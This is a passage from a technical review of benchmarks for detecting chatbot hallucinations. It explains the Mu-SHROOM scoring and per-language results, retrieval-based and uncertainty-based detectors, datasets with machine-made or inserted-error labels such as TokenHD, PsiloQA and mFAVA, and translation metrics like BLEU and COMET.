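IoU is closely related to F1. Let I be the number of characters in both sets and U the number in either. Precision is I divided by the detector's marks, and recall is I divided by the gold marks, so their harmonic mean is 2I divided by the sum of both sets. That sum is U + I, because it counts the shared characters twice. Dividing the top and bottom by U gives

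F1 = 2I / (U + I) = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU)

An IoU of 0.40 is therefore an F1 of 0.57. The conversion is exact for a single answer but not for an average. If a detector scores 1 on one answer and 0 on another, its average IoU and average F1 are both 0.50, but the formula would give an F1 of 0.67. The formula converts an average IoU into the highest average F1 the detector could have had.

The organisers used Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, to compare a detector's probabilities with the soft labels. They ranked the characters of an answer by soft label and again by the detector's probability, with tied characters sharing an average rank, and correlated the two sets of ranks. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. If a team submitted only marks, the organisers gave marked characters a probability of 1 and all others 0. If a team submitted only probabilities, the organisers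 counted every character above 0.5 as marked.

The two scores can favour different detectors. In the example, suppose that the answer has 20 characters:

| Detector | IoU | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Marks the 4 shared characters | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Marks all 10 characters | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Gives each character its soft label as a probability | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Marking all 10 characters lowers IoU because most annotators did not mark 6 of them. It also raises the correlation, since those 6 rank above the 10 other characters, which nobody marked. The official ranking is by IoU and uses the correlation only to break ties.

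### Agreement and results by language

The table gives annotator agreement on the test set, the IoU of a detector that marks every character, and the scores of the winning submission in each language.

| Language | Annotator agreement | IoU, marking everything | Best IoU | Winner's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Hindi | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Catalan | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
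| Farsi | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| English | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Finnish | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| French | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Swedish | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| German | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Basque | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Czech | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Spanish | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

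Agreement was lowest in English, Spanish and Chinese, which also had the most annotators per answer. Most languages had three, but Spanish had six, Chinese up to six and English up to twelve. A character marked by only one annotator counts as one divided by the number of annotators, so annotators who mark entirely different characters score 0.33 if there are three of them and 0.08 if there are twelve.

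Vázquez and colleagues recalculated agreement for these three languages with smaller random groups of annotators. Agreement rose, but group size did not explain all of the difference. Working conditions may also have contributed, because English and Chinese annotators each labelled only about 20 answers and had no briefing session. In most other languages, the same three people labelled all the answers.

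The best English detector scored 0.65 and the annotators' agreement was 0.49, but these numbers measure different things, so the detector did not necessarily outperform the annotators. Every stray mark lowers agreement, but detectors are scored against majority labels, which leave out most stray marks. In the worked example, a detector can score 1 even though agreement is 0.60. Detectors tended to score higher on answers where annotators agreed more, but the correlations were modest, from 0.16 in Italian to 0.37 in Chinese.

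The competition attracted 43 teams and 2,618 submissions, with 41 teams in English and between 21 and 32 in most other languages. The best IoU ranged from 0.53 in Spanish to 0.79 in Italian, but these scores are hard to compare without the column for a detector that marks everything. That baseline equals the average share of an answer that a majority of annotators considered hallucinated. In Farsi, where the share was 20 per cent, the winner scored 0.51 above the baseline. In Chinese the winner scored only 0.08 above it, and just six teams exceeded it.

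Liu and Chen attribute some of the Chinese results to flaws in the data. Their example is an answer about a Russian film director that degenerates into stray percentages and brackets. It is hard to decide what counts as a hallucination in such text, and they found that annotators had marked symbols such as "%" in some places but not others.

Most of the rankings are also fragile. Vázquez and colleagues drew 100,000 random resamples of the test answers and counted how often each team still beat the one below it. The Arabic winner stayed ahead of the runner-up in 65 per cent of the resamples. Catalan and English were the only languages in which the winner stayed ahead in more than 95 per cent.

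### A winner with almost no correlation

The winning system for Spanish had the best IoU but a correlation of 0.01. Vázquez and colleagues take this to mean that the system was good at yes-or-no decisions but poor at ranking characters. A simpler explanation is that the submitted probabilities were all the same.

By a special rule, a detector that gives every character the same probability gets a correlation of 1 on an answer that no annotator marked, and 0 on most others. Two of the 152 Spanish answers seem to have had no marks, so such a detector would score 2/152, or 0.0132, which is exactly what the winner scored. The same team's best submissions in English and German also score exactly what such a detector would. If the team had submitted only spans, the organisers would have converted them to ones and zeros, and spans that accurate would have produced a clearly positive correlation.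 Another of the team's Spanish submissions had a correlation of 0.38 and an IoU of 0.36.

The HausaNLP team had the opposite problem in English, with a correlation of 0.42 but an IoU of 0.03, the same as marking nothing would score. Its probabilities ranked the characters fairly well but probably stayed below the cutoff of 0.5, so no characters counted as marked. Kobus and colleagues noticed a milder form of this in one of their detectors and raised its IoU by lowering the cutoff. Either score alone can therefore reflect how a team formatted or calibrated its predictions, as well as how well it found hallucinations.

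### What retrieval added

Just over half of the submissions used retrieval, meaning they gave the detector search results from Wikipedia or the web. A randomly chosen submission with retrieval had a higher IoU than one without it about 70 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Teams described their own systems for this comparison, and those that used retrieval may also have used better models. On the same measure, submissions that used a DeepSeek model beat the others 78 per cent of the time.

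Kobus and colleagues' results are more informative because they ran the same two models with and without retrieval. They trained XLM-R on artificial errors and prompted Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with two examples. The table gives both models' IoU on the test set and, for comparison, the scores from marking all the text as hallucinated.

| Detector | English | German | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
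| Marking everything | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| XLM-R without retrieval | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| XLM-R with retrieval | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Gemini without retrieval | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Gemini with retrieval | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Retrieval raised scores by 0.05 to 0.19 in all eight comparisons, even though Kobus and colleagues searched only the English Wikipedia, using translated questions, and found the right pages less reliably for the three languages other than English. Without retrieval, Gemini scored slightly worse in French than marking everything as hallucinated would.

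Huang and colleagues found a similar gain with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, whose English IoU rose from 0.44 to 0.56 when it was given web search results. On the validation sets of ten languages, the search results improved scores in nine and slightly lowered them in Hindi.

These experiments are good evidence that detectors of chatbot errors need something to check the answer against. Even the detectors without retrieval had more than the answer's wording to work from, because large language models are trained on a great deal of Wikipedia and can reproduce some of the relevant facts. Retrieval adds the facts that a model can't reproduce and brings the detector's evidence closer to what the annotators read. Part of the gain may come from this match, since the labels record what Wikipedia supports.

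### From false facts to marked characters

Huang and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC) built the detector that placed first in five languages and had the best average rank. It first searched the web for the question, or for claims in the answer. A language model then identified the content that the search results did not support, and a final step converted that content into character positions.

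They tried three versions of the last two steps. In the simplest, the model copied out the unsupported phrases and a program located them in the answer, which gave an IoU of 0.56 in English. In another, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 corrected the answer with as few changes as possible, and a program marked the words that had changed. This method, which is close to the rule the annotators followed, scored 0.53. In the third, the team organised the search results into a network of facts and checked each statement against it. This version identified false facts reasonably well but scored only 0.22, because the model did not reliably match them to the right words.

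A detector can identify an error correctly and still get a low score for marking the wrong characters. Language models are also bad at counting characters, so Liu and Chen at Central China Normal University (CCNU) had the model copy the answer and put brackets around the hallucinated words. This raised the English IoU of a small Llama model from 0.34 to 0.40. They also told it to ignore spelling mistakes, since annotators rarely marked them, but this lowered the score to 0.29. They suspect that the model could not distinguish spelling mistakes from hallucinations.

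### Imitating a group of annotators

Both teams also tried to reproduce the annotators' disagreement. Liu and Chen ran the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 twelve times on each answer, each time in a different expert role suggested by another language model. In each run, the model first wrote its own answer to the question, then read a summary of a Wikipedia page and marked the hallucinations. Liu and Chen used the share of runs in which the model marked a token as the predicted probability that the token was hallucinated.

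This system came first in Hindi, with an IoU of 0.75, and fifth in English, with 0.54. It tended to rank higher on correlation than on IoU, as expected of a method that imitates a vote. An experiment in one language cost about 15 cents with DeepSeek-V3 and 10 dollars with GPT-4o.

Huang and colleagues averaged the output of five detectors, treating each as an annotator. In English, the combination had a correlation of 0.65, against 0.49 to 0.55 for the individual detectors, and a slightly higher IoU than any of them. But across all languages, combining detectors usually raised the correlation and lowered the IoU. Averaging seems to work well for predicting how many people will mark a character, but less reliably for finding the exact boundaries of the spans the majority marked.

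### Uncertainty without evidence

Vemula and Krishnamurthy used no evidence. Their detector relies on the idea that a model will give consistent answers when it knows a fact and varied ones when it is making something up. They had a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answer each question 20 times, divided the original answer into short overlapping windows, and looked for similar passages among the 20 new answers. Each window received a score:

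score = 0.4 × semantic entropy + 0.4 × lexical entropy + 0.2 × (1 − matches / 20)

The two entropies measure how much the matching passages vary in meaning and in wording. The last term is high when few of the new answers contain a similar passage. The detector marked windows that scored above a threshold (0.5 in English) and merged overlapping ones.

Its English IoU was 0.37, barely above the 0.35 for marking every character, and in Chinese, Finnish and Swedish it did worse than that baseline. It beat the baseline by more in Italian (0.40 against 0.28) and Farsi (0.31 against 0.20). Its English correlation was 0.21, so it still ranked characters better than chance.

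This is not a fair test of uncertainty methods in general, because the method measured Llama's uncertainty rather than that of the chatbot that wrote the answers. The sampling settings also kept the 20 answers similar, which left less variation to detect. A team from the University of Zurich compared answers in a similar way but could draw them from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, or from the chatbot that wrote the original. Their method scored 0.49 in English and 0.68 in Italian. A stronger model's answers probably serve as evidence because they are more often correct, but no method of this kind can catch an error that a model repeats every time.

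Some teams combined the two approaches. The SmurfCat team trained detectors on PsiloQA, an artificial dataset it had built from Wikipedia, and refined their predictions with uncertainty measures. It finished in the top ten in every language. All of these scores come from models available by early 2025. Huang and Lane have since tested other detectors on the English items in SHAM-Bench.

### SHROOM-CAP: questions about research papers

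The next dataset in the series, *SHROOM-CAP* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025), returned to one verdict per answer. Speakers of nine languages each wrote questions about award-winning papers in language technology, about 100 per language, and two or three chatbots per language answered them. The prompt named the paper but did not include its text, so the chatbots again had to answer from memory. Teams received the paper's title, abstract and web address, which made evidence much easier to find than in Mu-SHROOM.

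Annotators recorded separately whether each answer contained a factual mistake or a fluency mistake, such as bad grammar. English, French, Hindi, Italian and Spanish have training, validation and test data. Bengali, Gujarati, Malayalam and Telugu have only test data, and the organisers did not announce these languages until the test phase began. The test data contain 4,386 answers.

The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 for answers with a mistake and the F1 for answers without one. The team MEDUSA, which gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini retrieved text, had the best factuality score, 0.92 in English. SmurfCat came first in the other eight languages on the final leaderboard in Helsinki-NLP's *Welcome to CHOMPS 2025 Shared Task* (2025), with scores of 0.76 to 0.87 in French, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, and 0.64 to 0.72 in the four surprise languages.

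Sinha and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are harder to detect in languages with fewer resources. That is plausible, but the surprise languages also lacked training data, and the share of wrong answers varied greatly between languages. If a share p of the answers contain a factual mistake, a detector that calls every answer wrong has a macro-F1 of p / (1 + p). That detector's published scores imply that about 88 per cent of the English answers, a third of the Italian ones and 98 per cent of the Bengali ones were wrong. Macro-F1 weights correct and wrong answers equally as classes, so half of the Bengali score depends on about a dozen correct answers out of 798, and a few guesses could change it considerably.

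Only five teams took part in the test phase, and SmurfCat made 1,514 of the 1,571 submissions. About 94 per cent of the submissions used retrieval, but because nearly all came from one team, this is weak evidence of how well retrieval works for others. The dataset has no span labels, so researchers cannot use it to check whether a detector that correctly rejects an answer has found the words that make it wrong.

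## Token labels produced by models and by inserted errors

Mu-SHROOM's annotators marked only about 1,900 test answers. Training a detector can take tens of thousands of labelled texts, so researchers have looked for ways to get token labels with less manual annotation. One is to have a strong language model identify the errors in a text, then convert its output into labels. Another is to insert errors into a correct text at known positions, as HaDes did with BERT's substitutions.

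### TokenHD: critics that vote on each token

Min and colleagues built TokenHD to find mistakes in mathematical solutions. A solution has no source text to check it against, so a hallucination here is a wrong calculation, an invalid inference or an unsupported claim. GPT-4o-mini wrote two solutions to each problem, and filtering left about 49,000 solutions for training.

Four language models served as critics: o4-mini, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B and R1-Qwen3-8B. Each critic read a problem and its solution, without an answer key, and copied out every passage it considered wrong. It did this several times per solution because a model's criticisms vary between attempts.

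The copied passages often differed from the solution in small ways, such as the formatting of a formula. Only 64 per cent matched exactly, ranging from 27 per cent for R1-Qwen3-8B to 96 per cent for GPT-4.1. Min and colleagues therefore had o4-mini find the original wording of each unmatched passage, in up to three rounds, which raised the share of matched passages to 98 per cent. A program then labelled every token that overlapped a matched passage 1 and all other tokens 0.

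Averaging a critic's attempts gives each token a score between 0 and 1. Min and colleagues then took a weighted average of the four critics' scores, choosing the weights that brought it closest to labels from two more expensive models, GPT-5 and o3, on a small set of solutions. The weights were about 0.60 for o4-mini, 0.30 for GPT-4.1, 0.09 for QwQ-32B and almost 0 for R1-Qwen3-8B.

Suppose o4-mini marks a token in half of its attempts, GPT-4.1 marks it every time, and the other models never do. The combined score is 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.60. With equal weights it would be 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375, below the usual cutoff of 0.5.

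Weighting the critics raised the F1 of their combined labels from 0.60 to 0.78, measured against labels from GPT-5 and o3. Most of the gain came from o4-mini. A token that o4-mini never marks can score at most about 0.40, even if all the other critics mark it. Dropping the two weakest critics left the F1 at 0.79. Still, detectors trained on the combined scores did better than one trained on o4-mini's labels alone, so the other critics also helped.

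The detectors are small Qwen3 models that learn to predict the combined score of each token. Hallucinated tokens are rare, so Min and colleagues gave them more weight in the training loss:

loss = −[w₁ × a × log(s) + w₀ × (1 − a) × log(1 − s)]

Here *a* is the critics' combined score and *s* is the detector's prediction. The weight w₁ is the share of tokens with low combined scores, and w₀ is the share with high ones. If 5 per cent of the tokens have high scores, w₁ is 0.95 and w₀ is 0.05, so missing a hallucinated token adds 19 times as much to the loss as an equally confident false alarm.

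### What the TokenHD detectors scored

GPT-5 and o3 also supplied the gold labels for the test. The table gives each model's F1 on flawed solutions and the average share of tokens it wrongly flagged in correct solutions. Math-500 is a set of competition problems, and OlympiadBench is a harder set.

| Model | Math-500: F1 | Math-500: wrongly flagged (%) | OlympiadBench: F1 | OlympiadBench: wrongly flagged (%) |
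|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.4 |
| o4-mini | 0.71 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.49 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.2 |
| TokenHD, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.64 | 5.2 | 0.65 | 6.8 |
| TokenHD, 8 billion parameters | 0.65 | 1.3 | 0.68 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.4 |

Min and colleagues emphasise that their smallest detector beats QwQ-32B, a model about fifty times larger. It does better on flawed solutions but also raises many more false alarms. In a correct solution of 500 tokens, it would flag about 26 tokens, while QwQ-32B would flag one. The 8-billion-parameter version is a better compromise, and it is much cheaper to run than o4-mini because it produces its scores without writing out any reasoning.

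GPT-5 and o3 did not always mark the same tokens, so GPT-5 scores below 1 even though it helped make the gold labels.

The detectors transferred unevenly to other text. On Math-500, the largest detector's F1 was 0.65 for solutions by GPT-4o-mini and 0.41 for solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash. On two sets of programming problems, its F1 was 0.49 and 0.41 for GPT-4o-mini's code, and 0.22 and 0.28 for Gemini's. Adding code and Gemini's solutions to the training data raised the four code scores to between 0.57 and 0.74, but raised the score on Gemini's Math-500 solutions only to 0.42.

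Min and colleagues also tested whether the labels help a model fix its own errors. They told GPT-4o-mini that its solution was wrong and gave it three attempts to correct the solution. It succeeded 16.9 per cent of the time without help, 19.9 per cent with the detector's marks, and 20.3 per cent with the gold labels. The detector's marks were nearly as useful as the gold labels, but knowing where the errors were did not help much.

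### PsiloQA: one model writes the questions and the labels

In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) describe how they built PsiloQA, the dataset that the SmurfCat team used for Mu-SHROOM. It covers the same fourteen languages, and its answers contain mistakes that chatbots made without being told to.

GPT-4o wrote three questions of increasing difficulty about a Wikipedia passage, each with a correct answer. One of 24 other models then answered each question without seeing the passage. GPT-4o compared each response with the passage and its own answer, then copied out the response with tags around any words inconsistent with them. For example, one passage says that the American lithographer Lillian Richter was born in 1915. A model answered 1932, and GPT-4o tagged that year.

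Automatic checks removed 6,575 items, including those in which GPT-4o had changed the answer while copying it. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, identified subjective questions, questions that made no sense without the passage, and refusals to answer. The finished dataset has 63,792 training items, 3,355 validation items and 2,897 test items. Labelling cost an estimated $535, or less than a cent per answer. Rykov and colleagues estimate that human labels for the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents, cost roughly $3,000, or about 50 cents per answer.

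PsiloQA, like Mu-SHROOM, can label a true detail as a hallucination if the evidence doesn't mention it. This is more likely in PsiloQA because GPT-4o checked each answer against a short passage rather than a whole article.

The table gives the IoU of four detectors on the test set. Focus estimates how uncertain a model is about each token. Qwen2.5-32B had three examples in its prompt. LettuceDetect is an English detector trained on RAGTruth, and mmBERT is a small multilingual model that Rykov and colleagues trained on PsiloQA.

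| Detector | English | German | Farsi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| mmBERT | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Focus and two other uncertainty methods had identical scores in English, Czech, Finnish and Hindi. The most likely explanation is that the best threshold for all three marked every character. If so, marking every character scores 0.46 in English, which is higher than the scores of both Qwen2.5-32B and LettuceDetect.

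mmBERT's lead is large, but it had learned from GPT-4o's labels and the test measures agreement with more of them. Three people with master's degrees marked 100 of the English test answers using the same instructions as GPT-4o. Their average IoU with one another was 0.77. GPT-4o's IoU with their combined marks was 0.71, where a character counted if any of the three had marked it. Rykov and colleagues reasonably conclude that GPT-4o is a reliable annotator when it has the correct answer in front of it, although they checked only English.

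Because mmBERT agrees with GPT-4o about as closely as people do, a detector that scores well above 0.71 in English may be reproducing GPT-4o's labeling patterns more closely without finding errors any better.

Mu-SHROOM's human labels offer an independent test. mmBERT, trained only on PsiloQA, scored 0.73 in Italian, 0.72 in Hindi and 0.58 in English, not far behind the competition winners' 0.79, 0.75 and 0.65. It beat the winner in German, 0.64 to 0.62, but in Chinese (0.38) and Swedish (0.49) it did worse than marking every character, which scores 0.48 and 0.54. The comparison with the winners is rough because mmBERT was designed to read a passage with each answer, while the teams had to find their own evidence.

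Training on the English part of PsiloQA gave an IoU of 0.59 on Mu-SHROOM's English answers, against 0.40 for training on RAGTruth. That is impressive for such inexpensive labels, but PsiloQA has more English items than RAGTruth and resembles Mu-SHROOM in its questions and models. On two less similar datasets, the choice between PsiloQA and RAGTruth made little difference to IoU, and SHAM-Bench found that PsiloQA's detector marks too much as hallucinated in other kinds of text.

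### HalluVerse25 and Halluverse-M3: inserting one error at a time

Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025), in *HalluVerse25*, began with Wikipedia biographies in English, Arabic and Turkish. GPT-4 picked five factual sentences from each and inserted an error into each sentence. A random draw decided which of three types it would be:

- An entity error changes a name, date, place or similar detail. In one sentence, the founder of Indonesia's National Awakening Party became the founder of the Democratic Party of Japan.
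- A relation error changes how things are connected. "After the war's tide decisively turned against Japan" became "turned with Japan".
- A sentence error replaces a whole claim. A companion of Muhammad who had "at least two wives" in the original "won a Nobel Prize for Physics" in the edited version.

Two native speakers per language compared each edited sentence with its original and named the type of error. They rejected edits that were ungrammatical or still true. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 in English, 0.72 in Arabic and 0.81 in Turkish. They settled disagreements by discussion. The final dataset has 1,310 English, 828 Arabic and 978 Turkish pairs. If GPT-4 returned five sentences for every biography, the annotators rejected about a fifth of the English edits and a quarter of the Turkish ones.

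In the instructions to GPT-4, two of the three "original" sentences in the examples of entity errors are false. One says Neil Armstrong landed on Mars, and the other says Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes in Chemistry, when one of hers was in Physics. It is unclear whether these errors affected GPT-4's edits, but they show why people needed to check the edits.

In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) added Hindi and applied the method to answers to factual questions and dialogue summaries. They translated the English texts by machine, had native speakers check the translations, and inserted one error into each text. Kappa ranged from 0.74 in Hindi to 0.83 in English. Relation errors often came out ungrammatical in Hindi and Turkish, so annotators discarded more items in those languages. This left fewer relation errors in Hindi and Turkish, so differences in average scores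 between languages may partly reflect different mixes of errors.

Both datasets test whether a model can name the type of an error, not whether it can find one. The model sees the original and edited texts side by side and is told that there is an error. On HalluVerse25, GPT-4o named the right type 80 per cent of the time in English, 82 per cent in Arabic and 75 per cent in Turkish. It correctly labelled 99 per cent of the English entity errors but only 52 per cent of the sentence errors, and it called most of the rest entity errors. This may be because the definitions overlap, since a false claim about a Nobel Prize also introduces a wrong entity.

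GPT-4o was the most accurate model on Halluverse-M3 in every language, scoring 81 to 89 per cent on answers and 72 to 80 per cent on summaries. It had also inserted the errors, which Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge may have helped it. For the summaries, the models compared the edited text with a human-written summary rather than the dialogue, so the test does not measure faithfulness to the source.

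The pairs could still provide token labels. A program could compare the two versions and mark the words that differ, much as Zhou and colleagues derived their training labels from edit distance. For "turned with Japan", it would mark only "with".

### Span labels for code and tool output

In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) recorded the position of each error as they inserted it. They produced 74,285 examples, half of them with errors, from programming code, the output of software tools, research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia articles. An error's position matters more in code than in most prose because a single wrong word can stop a program from working.

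The code examples come from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems and the changes that fixed them. Kovács and colleagues treated each fix as a correct answer to a developer's request. The language model Gemma 4 31B proposed small replacements, specifying the exact text to remove and the text to insert. A program made each replacement and recorded which characters had changed. In one example, the program labelled only the invented name `set_active_device` in the command `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`.

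The program rejected a replacement if the original text appeared more than once, if nothing changed, if the edit covered too much of the answer, or if a supposedly invented name already existed in the evidence. About half of the attempts on code passed. Correct code can refer to functions defined in other files, which a detector might mistake for invented ones, so Kovács and colleagues added those definitions to the evidence.

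The researchers then reviewed all 2,038 code examples in the test set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged possible problems, and the researchers made the final decisions. They removed 23 examples, deleted 23 invalid spans, reclassified five examples as correct and tightened the boundaries of 235 spans. The test set has a little under 2,000 spans, so about one in eight had included too much text, even though the program had a record of exactly which characters it had changed. In 3 of 44 disputed cases, the "error" matched the original code. Nobody reviewed the training labels or the other test sets in this way.

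The table gives the character-level F1 of a trained detector with 2 billion parameters and, for comparison, of gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model that was given only instructions.

| Text | Trained detector | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Research papers | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Software documentation | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Wikipedia | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| PsiloQA | 0.73 | – |
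| RAGTruth | 0.57 | – |

The large model did reasonably well on prose but poorly on code. It and another large model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, tended to flag new lines as hallucinations because those lines did not appear in the existing files. A fix has to contain something new, so a detector must judge whether a new line follows from the request.

The trained detector scored lowest on RAGTruth, where models made the errors without being asked to and human annotators marked them. Inserted errors in prose may be easier to find, but the annotators' span boundaries are also less consistent, which could lower the score. The table can't separate these two explanations.

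### Comparing machine-made labels with human ones

The mFAVA dataset provides clearer evidence because its texts have both kinds of label. GPT-4 answered questions in 30 languages and then inserted errors into its own answers (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*). For five of the languages, people also labelled these answers. They could consult a Wikipedia page but didn't know which parts GPT-4 had changed. The table gives the F1 of one detector against each set of labels.

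| Language | GPT-4's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Russian | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Turkish | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Arabic | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.59 |

The texts and the detector are the same in both columns, so the drop of 0.11 to 0.25 comes entirely from the labels. Ul Islam and colleagues attribute the drop to the training data, which also contained errors inserted by GPT-4. The detector had probably learned to recognise GPT-4's edits, which are not always words a person would call unsupported. Inconsistent human marking may also have lowered the scores, because annotators agreed more with GPT-4 than with one another. If anything, the selection of human labels favoured agreement with GPT-4, because where five people had marked the same answer, the researchers kept the version from the annotator who agreed most with GPT-4.

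Machine-made labels can still be good enough for some purposes. The main aim of the study was to estimate how often models hallucinate, using the formula

hallucination rate = (precision × flagged tokens) / (recall × all tokens)

The estimate depends on the ratio of precision to recall, so it can still be accurate even if both are overestimated. Across five languages and three models, the rates based on GPT-4's labels had a correlation of 0.83 with those based on human labels.

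A labelling model can also miss errors, and using several models helps only if they miss different ones. TokenHD has a partial safeguard, because a wrong final answer means that the solution contains a mistake. But Min and colleagues discarded training solutions that had a wrong answer if the critics found no error in them. Their test also includes only entirely correct solutions and solutions in which GPT-5 or o3 found an error, so a detector gets no credit for finding mistakes that both models missed.

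On a scale from 1 to 5, human raters gave TokenHD's gold labels for mathematics and science 4.69 for accuracy and 4.57 for completeness, and its labels for code 4.40 for accuracy and 4.69 for completeness. However, the raters were judging existing labels with help from Gemini 3.1 Pro. People who marked the solutions from scratch might have found errors missing from the labels.

A builder who inserts errors into a text knows what changed but not whether the rest is correct. GPT-4 wrote the mFAVA answers from memory, so any mistake it made before inserting errors would be labeled correct. This problem is less likely in HalluVerse25, which starts from Wikipedia sentences, and in the code examples, which start from working fixes.

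Inserted errors may also be unrealistic, as in HaDes. A chatbot is unlikely to say that a seventh-century Arab won the Nobel Prize for Physics unless someone asks it to. The mFAVA annotators judged that 47 per cent of the errors they marked were unlikely or very unlikely to fool a reader, and that 41 per cent were likely or very likely to. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination benchmarks, warns that performance on such synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones.

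Detectors trained on inserted errors can sometimes find genuine ones, at least in part. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on errors that Qwen3-32B had inserted into peer reviews of research papers. Their token-level F1 changed by no more than 0.02 when other models inserted the errors, which suggests that they had not just learned Qwen's style. One detector, tested on 1,161 genuine reviews in which annotators had found 20 hallucinations, caught all 20, with a false-positive rate of 22.1 per cent. If that rate is per review, the detector also flagged about 250 reviews without hallucinations, and only about one flag in fourteen was correct.

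## Translation: scoring against aligned sentence pairs

Researchers evaluate a machine translation system by having it translate one side of a parallel corpus, the source. They can compare the output with the source or with the other side of the corpus, the reference. The oldest automatic scores use only the reference, because a simple program can't compare sentences in different languages.

### Word overlap with a reference

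BLEU, which dates from 2002, measures how many of the output's words and short phrases also occur in the reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the shares for runs of two, three and four words. BP is a brevity penalty, which stops a system from scoring well by writing only a few words that are likely to match. The penalty is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the number of words in the reference and c is the number in the output.

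Suppose the Lyon notice also gives a time: "La réunion aura lieu jeudi à 15 heures à Lyon". The reference is "The meeting will take place on Thursday at 3 pm in Lyon". One system outputs "We are meeting in Lyon on Thursday at 3 pm", which is faithful. Another outputs "The meeting will take place on Thursday at 5 pm in Lyon", which gets the time wrong by two hours.

| | Faithful paraphrase | Near copy with the wrong hour |
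|---|---|---|
| Single words (p₁) | 8 of 10 | 11 of 12 |
| Runs of two (p₂) | 5 of 9 | 9 of 11 |
| Runs of three (p₃) | 3 of 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Runs of four (p₄) | 2 of 7 | 5 of 9 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.82 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.73 |

The wrong translation scores almost twice as high as the faithful one. If the second system had written the correct "three pm", its score would still be 0.73, because any word that differs from the reference lowers the score by the same amount. If the first system had put the time before the day ("at 3 pm on Thursday"), it would share no run of four words with the reference and would score zero. Software usually smooths such zeros, and BLEU works better on a whole test set than on one sentence, but a few wrong numbers barely change a total of many thousands of matches. A related score, chrF, compares runs of characters and penalizes different forms of a word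 less. It also penalizes the wrong hour less, giving that translation about 0.91.

The reference may also be poor. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) reports on a competition at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Human annotators rated the references along with the machine translations, and the English–Russian reference ranked between ninth and eleventh of 19. BLEU's agreement with human ratings was 0.15 lower on the three language pairs with weak references than on pairs with strong ones. Several language models that scored translations without a reference agreed with human ratings more closely on those three pairs. The languages differ in other ways too, so the references may not explain the whole difference.

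WMT (2026) planned to produce its 2026 references by correcting machine translations or by generating and selecting translations automatically. This is cheaper than translating from scratch, but the references may retain mistranslations from the machine output.

### Metrics that read the source

Learned metrics are designed to compare meaning instead of wording. COMET-22, a neural network trained on people's ratings of earlier translations, predicts a rating from the source, the output and the reference. CometKiwi uses only the source and the output, which is called quality estimation, so it can score translations of text that has no reference. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's Gemma 3 language model to the same purpose. Researchers can also prompt a general-purpose language model for a rating.

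The WMT 2025 competition measured how well such metrics agreed with human ratings on which translation system was better and which translation of a given passage was better. The table gives averages over 14 language pairs. In the comparison of systems, an uninformative metric would score about 0.5.

| Metric | Text it reads besides the output | Comparing systems | Comparing translations |
|---|---|---|---|
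| GPT-4.1 | Source | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| chrF | Reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | Source and reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | None | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi | Source | 0.526 | 0.484 |

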